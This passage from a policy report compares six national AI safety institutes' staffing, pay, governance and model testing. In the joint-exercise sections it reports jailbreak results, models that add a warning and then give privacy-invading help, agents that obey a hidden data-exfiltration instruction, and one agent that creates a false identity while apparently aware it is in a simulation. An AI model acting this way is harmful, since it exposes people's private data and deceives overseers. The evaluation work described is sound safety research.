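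IndiaAI opened the call to public and private universities, research bodies, government agencies, companies, trusts and start-ups, provided they had technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure. This allowed private companies to apply, where much of India's engineering talent works. But a company that develops AI could also set up a cell and become part of the body that judges AI. This is much the same conflict of interest as with Japan's company secondees, and IndiaAI's exclusion of applicants with legal or regulatory problems does not address it.

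IndiaAI does not seem to have published a list of the partners it chose or what it pays them. The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has a page for the institute on its website, *AISI (AI Safety Institute)*. The centre is a plausible partner, but the page does not show that IndiaAI selected it or that it has set up a cell. Without a list, it is impossible to tell how many cells the network has or whether any of them can test a frontier model.

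### A director to settle the scope

The clearest information about the hub comes from a job advertisement, IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), which invited applications for one director of the safety institute by 2 June 2026. That deadline fell 16 months after the government announced the institute and almost 11 months after the extended deadline for partners.

The director's duties include finalising the institute's "scope of work", establishing and managing partnerships to get the hub-and-spoke model running, and recruiting researchers, engineers and policy specialists. The director would also oversee model evaluations and red-teaming, commission research, coordinate with the rest of the IndiaAI Mission and represent the institute abroad.

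The advertised duties included establishing partnerships and recruiting the technical team, which suggests that the centre did not yet have either. The word "finalisation" is weaker evidence, because it could mean approving a nearly complete plan, and job advertisements often exaggerate what a new person will be free to decide. In the spring of 2026 the centre was probably a few officials of the IndiaAI Mission who also had other work. The contact address for the 2025 call also suggests this, since it belonged to a fellow for the Global Partnership on AI, a separate international initiative.

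Meanwhile, the government was describing the institute as one of its achievements. In February 2026 the government's press office, PIB, listed it among the new institutions that govern AI in India. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that the institute was working to build safety, security and trust, and that the hub-and-spoke model connected universities, start-ups, industry and public bodies. The institute may well have been holding meetings and funding useful projects by then, but it had still not settled exactly what its purpose was.

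The terms of the job may not have helped. IndiaAI offered it on a "purely contractual/consolidated basis", which means a temporary contract with one lump sum in place of a basic salary and the usual allowances. This makes it easier to recruit from companies or foreign universities, because candidates don't have to join the civil service. But it is less attractive to senior Indian professors with permanent posts, who are among the people most likely to persuade universities to cooperate.

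The director would also have limited authority. IndiaAI expects the director to refer risks and delays to the "competent authority", the official with the power to decide, and to report regularly to senior leadership. This is normal for a unit inside a government programme, but it makes the head of the mission nearly as important as the head of the institute.

The mission's chief executive changed at about the same time. In an order dated 31 March 2026, the government moved Abhishek Singh from that post to the agency that runs national examinations, and it had not yet named a successor, according to *Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI Mission named director general of National Testing Agency* (2026). On 5 June, three days after the application deadline, the mission welcomed Saurabh Vijay as chief executive and Sudeep Shrivastava as chief operating officer (Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints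 Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026)). It introduced Vijay as the chief executive of UIDAI, which runs India's identity-number system, so he may hold both posts.

IndiaAI does not appear to have announced a director for the safety institute since then. The post was most likely still vacant in late 2026, or filled only recently, because an institute that needs partners at home and abroad has good reason to publicise a new director. IndiaAI could still have appointed one quietly.

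### Who can accept a test

A network can publish guidelines and hold conferences without much central authority. Testing a model requires more, because somebody has to accept the job, find people to do it and take them off other work. The ability to test models therefore seems a reasonable way to judge whether a network amounts to an institute.

Suppose a frontier lab offers France three weeks with an unreleased model that may be unusually good at hacking, but wants a confidentiality agreement first. INESIA can't sign one, so SGDSN would presumably sign for the state. ANSSI is part of SGDSN, and its specialists could start quickly if their chief agreed to postpone other work. PEReN and DGE are both in the economy ministry, so a request for PEReN's specialists would also stay within one institution.

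Inria and LNE are separate public establishments with their own management, so they would probably have to sign for themselves, choose the staff and decide which computers to use. Bodies with years of cooperation behind them could do this in a week or two, but the test lasts only three weeks. SGDSN might well decide to let ANSSI do the whole test alone, and the result would then come from the cybersecurity agency under INESIA's name.

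The four members could prepare for this by agreeing on the contract in advance and each naming two or three people who would be available within days. That would cost very little and require no new legal entity. France would then have something close to a testing team, though its staff would work for four different employers.

On paper, India's hub can assign work to its partners. A director could accept a test and give it to three cells the same day. The cells would have agreed to changing tasks when they took the grant, so they would have less reason to object than a French laboratory with its own programme. In practice, this requires a director, partners with trained staff, and secure access to the model at each site. A developer worried about leaks might accept access at one cell in Delhi but not at six across the country.

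India's position is therefore weaker than France's for now, although its design is better suited to quick decisions. If IndiaAI appoints a good director and picks capable partners, India could overtake France within a few years. The members of France's institute are unlikely to accept instructions from a common boss, because each has its own minister, budget and reputation.

### Who answers for the result

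A French publication from the time of INESIA's launch is a good example of how a network can share work and still make clear which agency is responsible. In February 2025 the cybersecurity agency ANSSI published *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of how attackers can exploit AI systems. ANSSI led the work, and Inria, LNE and PEReN contributed.

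CNIL, the data protection authority, and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, also contributed from outside INESIA. ANSSI got 19 international partners to sign the document, which it presented on 7 February. INESIA was a week old then, so most of the work must have happened before its launch. French experts could evidently cooperate without a national institute, as long as one agency was in charge.

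A disputed test would be harder to handle. ANSSI's hackers might report that a model can break into a hospital network, while LNE's engineers object that two successes in ten attempts prove little. Both could be right, since a model that succeeds twice is dangerous even if nobody can say how often it would succeed. If SGDSN, which is responsible for security, and DGE, which is responsible for business, jointly decide what to tell the prime minister, they have to agree on the wording, and a compromise could be less useful than either opinion.

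Appointing a lead member for each test would solve most of this. ANSSI could be responsible for results on hacking and LNE for results on reliability, and a member that disagreed could add a short dissent. The public and parliament would then know whom to blame for a mistake.

An institute with no accounts of its own is also difficult to audit. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit office, found that several priorities of the country's 2018–2022 AI strategy had made almost no progress, including some on training. Auditors could examine INESIA's work too, but they would have to find its costs in the budgets of four members and two steering offices. A joint annual report giving the number of staff assigned and tests completed would save them that work.

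Accountability in India is simpler in theory, because the partners answer to the hub for their grants and the director answers to the mission. It is weakest on the quality of the tests. An auditor can check that a university spent its grant on engineers, but not whether the engineers missed a dangerous ability in a model. To check that, the hub would need enough specialists of its own to repeat part of a cell's work, which limits how small even a good hub-and-spoke institute can make its hub.

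### The case for using what already exists

Institut Montaigne, one of France's best-known think tanks, proposed a different approach. In *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, it called for a French AI authority to evaluate the most advanced systems and help companies manage their risks. It thought France had fallen behind the UK, the US and Singapore, and wanted the government to begin with an evaluation centre in 2024.

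A new authority would have had a chief, a budget and employees who could not go back to other work. But many of the best candidates in France already worked at ANSSI, Inria and LNE. Hiring ten of ANSSI's specialists in attacks on AI would have weakened the cybersecurity agency without giving the country any more specialists. Those ten would also have lost daily contact with colleagues who deal with real attacks, and much of the value of their judgement comes from that contact.

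LNE also already has equipment and routines for storing test data, documenting procedures and dealing with manufacturers who dislike their results. A new agency would have spent a year or two learning this. The existing bodies together probably know more than any office of 50 people could about testing medical software, robots and chatbots, which is useful to a country that wants to test all three under a single law.

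This is a strong argument for INESIA as a way to support the AI Act. It is less convincing for frontier models, because the expertise has to exist before anyone can avoid duplicating it. None of the four members specialises in biology, which is also a gap in South Korea and Singapore. The French state has people who understand dangerous pathogens, some of them in the defence ministry, and SGDSN is well placed to find them, but outsiders would not know whether it has done so. France may have no existing team for the members to share that can test whether a model helps to make a biological weapon.

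The argument applies less well to India, where partners have to create new cells. If five universities each hired two people to attack chatbots, all five pairs would spend their first months building the same software. Ten people in one place would learn faster. India's better reason for a network is its size and languages. A team in Delhi would struggle to judge whether a model gives dangerous advice in Malayalam or Assamese, but a university where people speak the language could do it easily. The hub could build the common software once, give it to every cell, and leave the partners to do the work that needs local knowledge.

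## Why few people came from frontier AI companies

People from frontier AI labs are rare among the six institutes' known staff. At least four lab alumni help to lead or advise Canada's institute, and they are university professors who do this alongside their main jobs. At the other five institutes, no published career history shows a lab alumnus in a senior post.

### Who counts as a lab alumnus

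In this report, a lab alumnus is someone who used to work in research, engineering or safety at a frontier lab. A former salesperson at OpenAI doesn't count, and neither does a professor who only received a grant from Google. The definition also excludes people from older corporate laboratories, such as IBM's, and from domestic AI model developers, such as Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada.

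The definition of a frontier AI company is narrow because staff at frontier labs learn things that are hard to learn elsewhere, such as how a developer tests a model before release, which safeguards tend to fail, and how much effort it takes to get a dangerous answer. An engineer from Naver would know much of this too, so an institute can have relevant experience without having any staff from frontier labs.

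| Person | Post | Earlier career | Lab alumnus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akiko Murakami | Director, Japan | IBM Japan, Sompo Japan Insurance | No |
| Satoshi Sekine | Deputy director, Japan | Not given by the institute | Unclear |
| Kenji Hiramoto | Deputy director, Japan | Government IT adviser, Digital Agency, IPA | No |
| Suguru Nishimura | Deputy director, Japan | Communications ministry, Cabinet Office | No |
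| Kim Myung-joo | Director, South Korea | Seoul Women's University | No |
| Lam Kwok Yan | Executive director, Singapore | Universities, his own companies, INTERPOL | No |
| Nicolas Papernot | Co-director of Canada's research programme | Google Brain, University of Toronto | Yes |
| Catherine Régis | Co-director of Canada's research programme | Université de Montréal | No |

France and India are missing because two government offices steer the French institute, and India has not announced a director. The officials who took over the IndiaAI Mission in June 2026 are career civil servants.

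Murakami has the most experience in industrial AI of the three national directors. She was an AI researcher at IBM and then ran AI products there, according to the Japanese institute's recruitment guide. SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025) lists three companies that Lam founded or co-founded. The latest, TAU Express, grew out of a project with Singapore's Supreme Court to search for relevant cases. From 2020 he was also seconded part-time to INTERPOL, the international police organisation. Neither Murakami's work at IBM nor these roles of Lam's involved frontier models.

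Papernot's classification depends on which biography one reads. Brooks, announcing the appointment for CIFAR, listed Papernot's university posts but did not mention Google. The University of Toronto's *Nicolas Papernot* profile lists him as a research scientist since August 2018 at Google Brain, one of Google's main AI research groups, which Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023. According to the university's law faculty, he spent a year at Google DeepMind after his doctorate and still spends some of his time there.

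Neither university page has a date, so he may have left since. Either way, the year he worked there after his doctorate makes him a lab alumnus. If he is still there, he also works part-time for a company whose models a safety institute would want to test. His programme awards research grants and does not test Google's products, so the conflict of interest is fairly mild. CIFAR could still add the Google post to his official biography.

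### Three more lab alumni among Canada's advisers

The other three lab alumni belong to Yoshua Bengio's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives their careers in some detail:

- Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia, was a research manager at OpenAI and is a senior research adviser at DeepMind.
- David Duvenaud, of the University of Toronto, spent a year and a half at Anthropic. He led its alignment evaluations team and research projects on jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and sabotage.
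- Adam White, the scientific director of Amii in Edmonton, was a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind.

Two more of the group's ten members are borderline cases. Joelle Pineau led Meta's fundamental AI research team when she joined the group, and whether Meta counts as a frontier lab depends on how one ranks its models. Golnoosh Farnadi is a visiting researcher at Google, which may not be ordinary employment. The group has three lab alumni if neither is counted and five if both are.

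Duvenaud's experience is the most relevant. His work at Anthropic included testing whether its models were trying to deceive or sabotage users (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*). The UK institute would probably be keen to hire someone who had led a team running such tests.

He spends very little time advising Canada. The individual advisers are volunteers with two-year terms, and the group normally meets by videoconference every six to eight weeks, or seven to nine times a year. If each meeting lasted two hours, he would spend less than 20 hours a year in meetings. That is enough time to tell the government which tests matter, but not to run many of them.

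### Most of the staff are anonymous

A full count is impossible because the institutes publish so few names. The Japan AI Safety Institute named five executives in its July 2026 presentation. It has about 31 staff, so roughly five in six would be unnamed. A former OpenAI engineer could work on the evaluation team without outsiders knowing.

Published biographies don't reliably show who has worked at a frontier lab either. As Brooks reported, CIFAR published one for each of the 11 members of Canada's research council. None mentions a job at a frontier lab, but Papernot had one, and others might have too. In Singapore, the Digital Trust Centre's staff list is more useful for finding out what people study than where they used to work. Counting former frontier-lab staff in France would require career histories from four organisations.

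The Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes probably have few or no frontier lab alumni in senior posts. The lack of announcements is some evidence for this. The UK institute publicises its recruits from frontier labs, and any of these three would have had good reason to announce a senior hire from a company like Anthropic. For junior posts, and for posts at any level in France and India, the evidence is too thin for even a rough estimate.

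### Pay

Low public salaries are the most obvious explanation. The Japan AI Safety Institute wrote in its March 2026 status report that AI specialists were scarce in Japan and abroad, and that limits on how the state treats civil servants made hiring harder. Three months earlier, the governing party had asked for salaries above the civil-service scale.

IPA acted on the party's request within 11 weeks. On 3 March 2026 it created a new type of post, the AI Safety Institute specialist, with seven salary grades from ¥9 million to ¥20.55 million a year. IPA's president can set a different salary in special circumstances. The specialists get no retirement allowance, and their contracts can last at most five years.

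The institute repeated its complaint about pay four weeks after IPA made this rule. The complaint may have been about its other employees, since the new posts are for highly qualified people who also manage others. A young engineer who only tests models might not qualify.

Job advertisements indicate what else such people could earn in Japan. NICT, one of the institute's partners, ties its pay to the civil service. It offered ¥515,000 to ¥534,000 a month for an AI security researcher with a doctorate or equivalent ability, and ¥459,000 to ¥682,000 for a technical post in AI safety evaluation. In the private sector, Michael Page's *Research Engineer・Research Scientist（Responsible AI）（HAN）* (2026) advertised a safety research job at a Japanese company that develops generative AI. At the top of the market, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI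 Problems* describes a safety research post on AI systems that help to build better versions of themselves.

| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| AI security researcher, NICT | ¥6.2–6.4 million, before any bonus |
| AI safety evaluation, NICT | ¥5.5–8.2 million, before any bonus |
| Safety researcher, Japanese AI developer | ¥6–18 million |
| AI Safety Institute specialist, IPA | ¥9–20.55 million |
| Safety researcher, OpenAI | Up to about ¥67 million, at ¥150 to the dollar |

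IPA's new scale is therefore at least competitive with the Japanese developer's, but OpenAI pays more than three times IPA's top grade. Japan could afford to match OpenAI's pay for a few people. Ten researchers at ¥67 million each would cost ¥670 million a year, less than 8% of the ¥8.8 billion the government set aside for the institute's expansion. IPA's president could approve this as an exception, but would have to explain to everyone else at IPA why ten newcomers earned so much more.

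The UK is the best counterexample to the pay explanation. Its institute's top salary in 2024 was reportedly ₩200 million (about ¥20 million), almost the same as IPA's top grade and less than a third of the OpenAI salary. The institute still hired people from OpenAI and Google. Evidently, some researchers will take a large pay cut for work that interests them, especially if it comes with good colleagues and access to unreleased models.

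South Korea tried to remove the pay barrier before its institute opened. On 26 June 2024 the government announced that public research institutes could spend their technology royalties on staff, which effectively abolished the salary cap for researchers. The next day ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, named Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI innovation centre at Naver Cloud, as a candidate for director.

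The Asia Business Daily reported at the time that Naver's chief executive had earned ₩600 million in 2023, excluding bonuses. That was twice as much as the head of the Institute for Basic Science, one of the best-paid leaders of a public research institute. ETRI's royalties averaged about ₩34 billion a year, so paying one director an extra ₩300 million would have used less than 1% of them. The newspaper thought ETRI could now pay the new director more than ETRI's president.

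In November the science ministry appointed Kim Myung-joo, a professor. Ha may have refused, or the ministry may have preferred Kim from the start. ETRI had the money for an executive's salary, but the institute still got an academic. Ha had not worked at a frontier AI company either. The reform may matter more for engineers, but royalties may not reliably fund permanent salaries, and ETRI's other laboratories also have a claim on them.

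### Where the researchers live

Frontier labs employ most of their researchers in a few places, mainly around San Francisco and in London. The UK institute can recruit people who already live nearby. An institute in Tokyo or Delhi usually has to persuade someone to move, perhaps with a family, for a job that may last only a few years.

Japan fits this explanation fairly well. When Anthropic's chief executive visited Prime Minister Takaichi in October 2025, Takaichi said she hoped for further investment in Japan, such as a development base, so Anthropic probably did not already have a large research office in Tokyo. Language also reduces the number of suitable candidates. The institute published its recruitment guide in Japanese, and many of its employees write guidelines for Japanese companies and ministries. An American who had tested models at OpenAI would be useful to the evaluation team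 but would struggle in most of the other jobs.

The explanation does not hold for Canada. Duvenaud and Papernot live and work in Toronto, White in Edmonton and Clune in British Columbia. Pineau and Farnadi hold posts at universities in Montreal, and Pineau's team at Meta had laboratories across Canada, the US and Europe. The government filled a third to a half of an advisory group with such people.

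Distance also makes a weak explanation in Paris. Google DeepMind and Meta both have researchers there, and the founders of Mistral, the French AI company, came from those two. The French state could therefore approach people without asking them to emigrate. Many of them probably prefer a start-up to a ministry because of pay and interest.

The number of lab researchers living in Singapore, Seoul or the large Indian cities is harder to estimate. Frontier labs have opened offices in Asia, but a sales office employs nobody who fits the definition. The institutes could also recruit nationals who work for labs abroad, and India has many engineers overseas, but they would have to offer more than a temporary contract. Citizenship and security-clearance rules may also exclude some candidates.

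### Secondments and grants favour other people

Japan borrows staff mainly through secondment contracts between IPA and a person's employer. This almost automatically excludes people who have left a lab such as OpenAI, because they have no company to sign the contract. OpenAI could lend a current employee, but that person would then help judge their own employer's models and those of its competitors.

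Japanese ministries can't supply staff with frontier lab experience, because very few people leave a frontier lab for a junior job in a ministry. The recruitment guide describes seven teams, and it lists employees of AI developers among the expected backgrounds for only two of them, the technology team and the team for practical uses of AI. The security team asks for security engineers and analysts instead.

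The most promising route into the Japanese institute for former employees of frontier AI companies is to apply directly for one of IPA's new specialist posts. This route opened only in March 2026, two years after the institute did, so their absence before then is weak evidence of whether they would have come had the route existed.

Canada's grants go to people with university posts. For example, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. The Catalyst projects CIFAR announced in 2026 cover subjects such as Indigenous control over data, the certification of AI for professional roles, and persuasive AI as a threat to democracy. An engineer who has just spent five years training models at OpenAI would be unlikely to lead one of these projects.

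Universities, however, can attract lab alumni. Clune, Duvenaud, White and Papernot all hold research chairs from CIFAR. A professor with such a chair can work at a lab for a year or two, then come back and publish freely. Canada's wider AI strategy therefore brought lab experience into the country, but because of the institute's design, it could use that experience only for advice and grant decisions. Apart from Papernot's, even these roles are small, and members of the research council get only a modest honorarium.

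Singapore never had to recruit a team for its institute. France's institute has four member organizations, each of which hires for its own purposes, so a former employee of a frontier AI company who wanted to work for the institute would have to join one of them.

### Did the institutes want people from frontier labs?

An institute that writes guidelines for hospitals and manufacturers has limited need for someone who knows how to attack an unreleased model. In its July 2026 presentation, Japan's institute still described its role as supporting public and private efforts to promote the safe use of AI. Murakami, who has worked for both an AI developer and a company that buys AI, is a good choice for that role. So are Hiramoto, who led data strategy at the Digital Agency, and Nishimura, who handled policy on medical data.

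Japan's Cabinet Office disagrees about cause and effect. In its April 2026 plan, it wrote that the institute produced only guides for companies because it lacked staff and money. It added that the institute had not examined AI systems for hidden backdoors or for attempts to manipulate people's opinions. By this account, the government wanted more technical work but had not funded it.

Both accounts are partly true, but the timing suggests that the mandate was the main cause. For almost two years the government assigned the institute work on standards and guidance, and its hiring changed little. Then, in December 2025, the governing party called for it to become an institute that the world's AI developers would ask to evaluate their models before release. The money came in the same fiscal year and the higher salaries by March, so the government was able to relax the pay rules quickly once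 it wanted a different kind of institute.

South Korea's choice of director also suits its institute's purpose. Bang had spoken of attracting the best scholars, even while he named an executive from Naver. Reporting Kim's appointment, The Asia Business Daily described him as an expert in AI ethics and reliability who planned to work with companies, universities and foreign institutes. A government may reasonably choose a director who is good at bringing such groups together and leave the testing to others.

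Only one of the 12 duties in IndiaAI's job advertisement for its director is mainly about evaluating models. A former Anthropic researcher who read the advertisement might reasonably conclude that the job was mostly administration.

But South Korea's six evaluators do test whether models help with hacking or biological weapons, and Singapore takes part in joint tests and runs exercises in attacking AI systems. Both institutes could already use lab alumni for this work. Their mandates explain why they didn't need one as director, but not why they have no publicly known lab alumni among their technical staff. Pay and location probably matter more for technical hires.

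Some governments may also prefer to keep their distance from the labs. The Japanese government describes its institute as a neutral public third party, and former lab employees may still have friends or shares at the companies they evaluate. Canada has sensible rules for handling such conflicts in its advisory group. Members speak for themselves, not their employers, and must withdraw from any discussion where they have a conflict of interest, which the minutes record. Similar rules would let an institute hire former lab employees and be open with the public about their conflicts of interest.

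### Which explanation fits which country

In Japan, the institute's mandate best explains the lack of staff from frontier AI companies up to the end of 2025, and low pay contributed. The new specialist posts weaken both explanations. If the institute still has none of these staff by 2028, the more likely causes will be language, distance and the five-year limit on contracts.

South Korea appointed a professor as director after loosening the salary cap, which suggests that pay did not decide the choice. The mandate and ETRI's habit of thinking in terms of scholars seem more important. For the six evaluators, pay is still a plausible explanation, because an institute with a total budget of ₩8.9 billion can't offer many large salaries.

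Singapore and France mostly reused people they already had, which alone is enough to explain why few of their staff came from frontier AI companies. This is more surprising in France because so many suitable people live in Paris. It is too early to tell whom India can attract, since few good researchers would join a technical team before knowing who would lead it.

Canada is the country where the design of government posts most clearly explains the lack of recruits from frontier AI companies. Lab alumni who care about safety live there and already advise the government, but there is no public team of testers for them to join. Duvenaud worked at Anthropic for a year and a half and is still a professor in Toronto. The government could fairly cheaply fund similar leave for professors like him at the National Research Council, where two or three at a time could train the permanent staff to test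 frontier models.

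## What the staffing meant for testing AI models

None of the six institutes has announced a pre-release test of a frontier lab's model. They have mostly tested models that anyone can download, built tools for companies, or written guidance. Hiring more former lab employees might have changed this if the obstacle was a lack of skill, but even skilled testers need access to the model.

### Five kinds of work

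People often use "testing" for five kinds of work that require different things from an AI developer. Pre-release testing requires the most. The developer has to give testers an unreleased model, and they often want a version without safeguards, because they can't see what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request.

Testing a released model usually takes only an account and money for usage. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, an institute can run it on its own computers without telling the developer. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of African projects, notes that these tests produce evidence only after the developer has decided to release the model.

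In a joint testing exercise, several institutes divide the work, so a small one can contribute a language or a few tasks. Institutes that build test tools produce software and questions that others use to check their own systems. Writing guidance doesn't require running a model.

| Country | Pre-release testing | Released models | Joint exercises | Test tools | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
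| Japan | Planned | – | Co-led one, ran some tests | Free tool for companies | Several guides, its main output |
| South Korea | Some Korean systems before launch | Korean and foreign models | Ran its own variations | Planned with OpenAI | – |
| Singapore | – | Red-teaming challenge | Led or co-led all three | Moonshot, a free testing platform | Instructions for the joint exercises |
| Canada | – | 11 models, by the Vector Institute | Translation, checking and analysis | Research projects | A blog post for evaluators |
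| France | – | Product tests by LNE | Ran its own variations | A cybersecurity benchmark | Risk analysis led by ANSSI |
| India | – | – | Not a member of the Network | Planned | Planned |

A dash means that the institute doesn't appear to have published an example, so the table may understate what some institutes do. South Korea's institute kept its evaluation results private after it opened in November 2024. ZDNet Korea reported that in June 2026 the institute decided to publish them gradually, including those for foreign and open-source models. Until it has published many of them, outsiders can't tell whether its six evaluators examine models thoroughly or run a few standard tests.

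The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. The Korean institute presented its model evaluations and its multimodal red-teaming, which attacks models with images or sound as well as text. Thirty people took part, about as many as the whole Japanese institute employed that spring (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*).

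### The Cabinet Office's verdict on Japan

The harshest published assessment of any of the six institutes came from Japan's government, about its own institute. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute couldn't build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. It contrasted this with institutes abroad that had dedicated test facilities and computing power and examined frontier models before release. That is a fair description of the UK and US institutes, but not of the other five in the table.

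The Cabinet Office also thought Japan's institute had failed to direct the national research institutes, which do have expertise in AI safety. The institute instead relied on their results and on contractors such as NEC. It checked no models for backdoors (hidden behaviour activated by a secret trigger) and, because it lacked staff and money, mainly produced guides for companies.

The Cabinet Office's examples of this reliance included a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer. The National Institute of Informatics created the data, and the safety institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. The dataset was very likely AnswerCarefully, a set of sensitive questions that the International Network used in 2025. Sharing the data was useful, but it didn't give the safety institute any practice in designing tests.

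The verdict is a little too harsh, because the institute ran some tests of its own in Japanese during a joint exercise. But Singapore had prepared the settings and the scoring method, and repeating a prepared test is much easier than finding a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute first builds a test environment and then uses it to find out whether AI can help with chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes or copyright infringement. It is to evaluate new products from companies that have signed memoranda with it, and later agents and robots. The roadmap runs to fiscal year 2028, so the institute may need two more years before it can regularly do what the UK institute does now.

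### A free test tool for companies

The institute's evaluation guide lists ten things for companies to check, such as toxic output, privacy and resistance to unexpected input. A company has to turn each into questions and scoring rules, which takes expertise that many companies lack. In September 2025 the institute released free software to help with this. It comes with questions and data based on the guides, and companies can adapt the source code to their own products.

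A month later the institute set up a task force of companies to try the tool and suggest improvements. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists 11 of the members, including Fujitsu, Microsoft, Preferred Networks and three companies from the NTT group. Mitsubishi Research Institute, a consulting firm, runs the secretariat.

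The members found that the tool had too few ready-made datasets for different uses and gave companies little help creating their own. They wanted it to compare the judgements of several AI models, cover agents and images, and handle attacks that take place over a long conversation. They also discussed clear thresholds. A company whose chatbot fails 3 questions out of 100 has to decide whether that is good enough, and employees who want to launch a product may disagree with those who manage its risks.

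NEC belongs to the task force, and the Cabinet Office named it as a contractor for what appears to be the same tool. NEC knows the software well, but it is in the awkward position of reviewing its own work. The four outside experts the task force interviewed specialise in law, governance and business practice. One of their suggestions was that a company should be able to use its test results as evidence of reasonable care. Companies would find this valuable, but it would also give them a reason to prefer an easy test.

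The tool suits an institute with few testers because a small office can commission software, publish it and listen to its users. The tool may reach far more products than 30 people could examine. But it probably can't show whether a frontier model can help someone make a virus. Finding that out takes people who keep trying new approaches, whereas a company that tests its own product can stop as soon as it likes the result.

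### The design of the 2025 joint exercises

The International Network has published three joint exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The second and third, in 2025, are better evidence of what small institutes can do, because the reports describe what each institute did.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the language part of the second exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third exercise, which was about AI agents and had two strands.

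| Exercise | Models tested | Size of the test | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 languages, up to 699 prompts in each | Singapore, with some runs by Japan and Australia |
| Third: data leaks and fraud | One closed model and one open-weight model | 9 languages, 156 tasks in each | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Third: cybersecurity | Two open-source models | 119 hacking tasks, normally 10 attempts at each | The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office |

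Singapore led the language exercise and the strand on leaks and fraud, and the UK led the cybersecurity strand. For the two that Singapore led, the other institutes translated the prompts or tasks into their own languages. Singapore ran the models on Moonshot and sent back the results with detailed instructions. People who knew each language checked the answers.

This division of labour made the work manageable. In a language with the full set of prompts, two models gave a total of 1,398 answers. One person spending two minutes on each could check them in about 47 hours, so even an institute with only a few staff could finish in a week or two.

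### Warnings followed by harmful advice

The second exercise covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Human checkers found that one model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model resisted only about half of them.

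Surprisingly, models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. When asked how to find someone's home from an internet address, a model warned that this might be illegal and then outlined some ways to try. Models also gave a warning followed by partial help in several other languages.

The same habit led to wrong verdicts from the AI model that Singapore used as an automatic judge. One user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested mentioned legal concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human checkers rejected it. The judge and the human checkers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu answers.

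Canada's contribution shows how much local knowledge matters. Its team checked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. A jailbreak expert from Anthropic could easily have missed that the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped a user copy the poem there would have done nothing wrong.

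Vij and colleagues based their results on only a single run in each language, and most languages had few checkers. They presented the scores as less important than the method, which seems right for a test of two models that were already available to everyone.

### Agents that leak data and commit fraud

In Singapore's strand of the third exercise, AI agents had simulated tools to send an email, read a file or transfer money. Some tasks were harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

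The agents did badly. Depending on the language, the better model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks and the other in about 14% to 35%. These scores measure competence as well as safety, because Seah and colleagues counted some technical failures as unsafe results. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it.

The pass rates are also imprecise. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, a 46% pass rate on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages mean very little.

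Automatic judges were less reliable than in the second exercise. The better judge disagreed with humans in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. At a 36% rate, the better judge would mislabel about 56 of the 156 tasks. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, but India's institute, which is supposed to specialise in Indian conditions, did not take part.

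Some agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while telling the user to use such simulations responsibly. Such results are hard to interpret because the agent might have refused in a real office. Better simulations would help, but software engineers need time to build them.

In the cybersecurity strand, the researchers studied how to test models more than how dangerous the models were. They changed one setting at a time, such as the agent's tools or the randomness of its output. Most of these changes made little difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more. Giving the agents more than a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) also barely helped.

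Even this exercise needed considerable computing power. Two models each attempted 119 tasks ten times, for a total of 2,380 attempts. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the basic test alone could have used almost six billion tokens. The actual number was lower because agents often succeeded or stopped before reaching the limit.

### What small teams can do

About 46 people contributed to the report on the second exercise and 70 to the report on the third. Adan and colleagues estimate that South Korea supplied seven contributors to each report, France three and then six, and Japan five and then three. These small groups contributed part-time and still produced useful work.

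Besides translating, South Korea's seven tried 11 settings for randomness in the third exercise and repeated the test five times at each. If they used all 156 tasks every time, they ran one agent 8,580 times. They also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one exception they couldn't explain. France tried another model on its own computers and rewrote the automatic judge's instructions.

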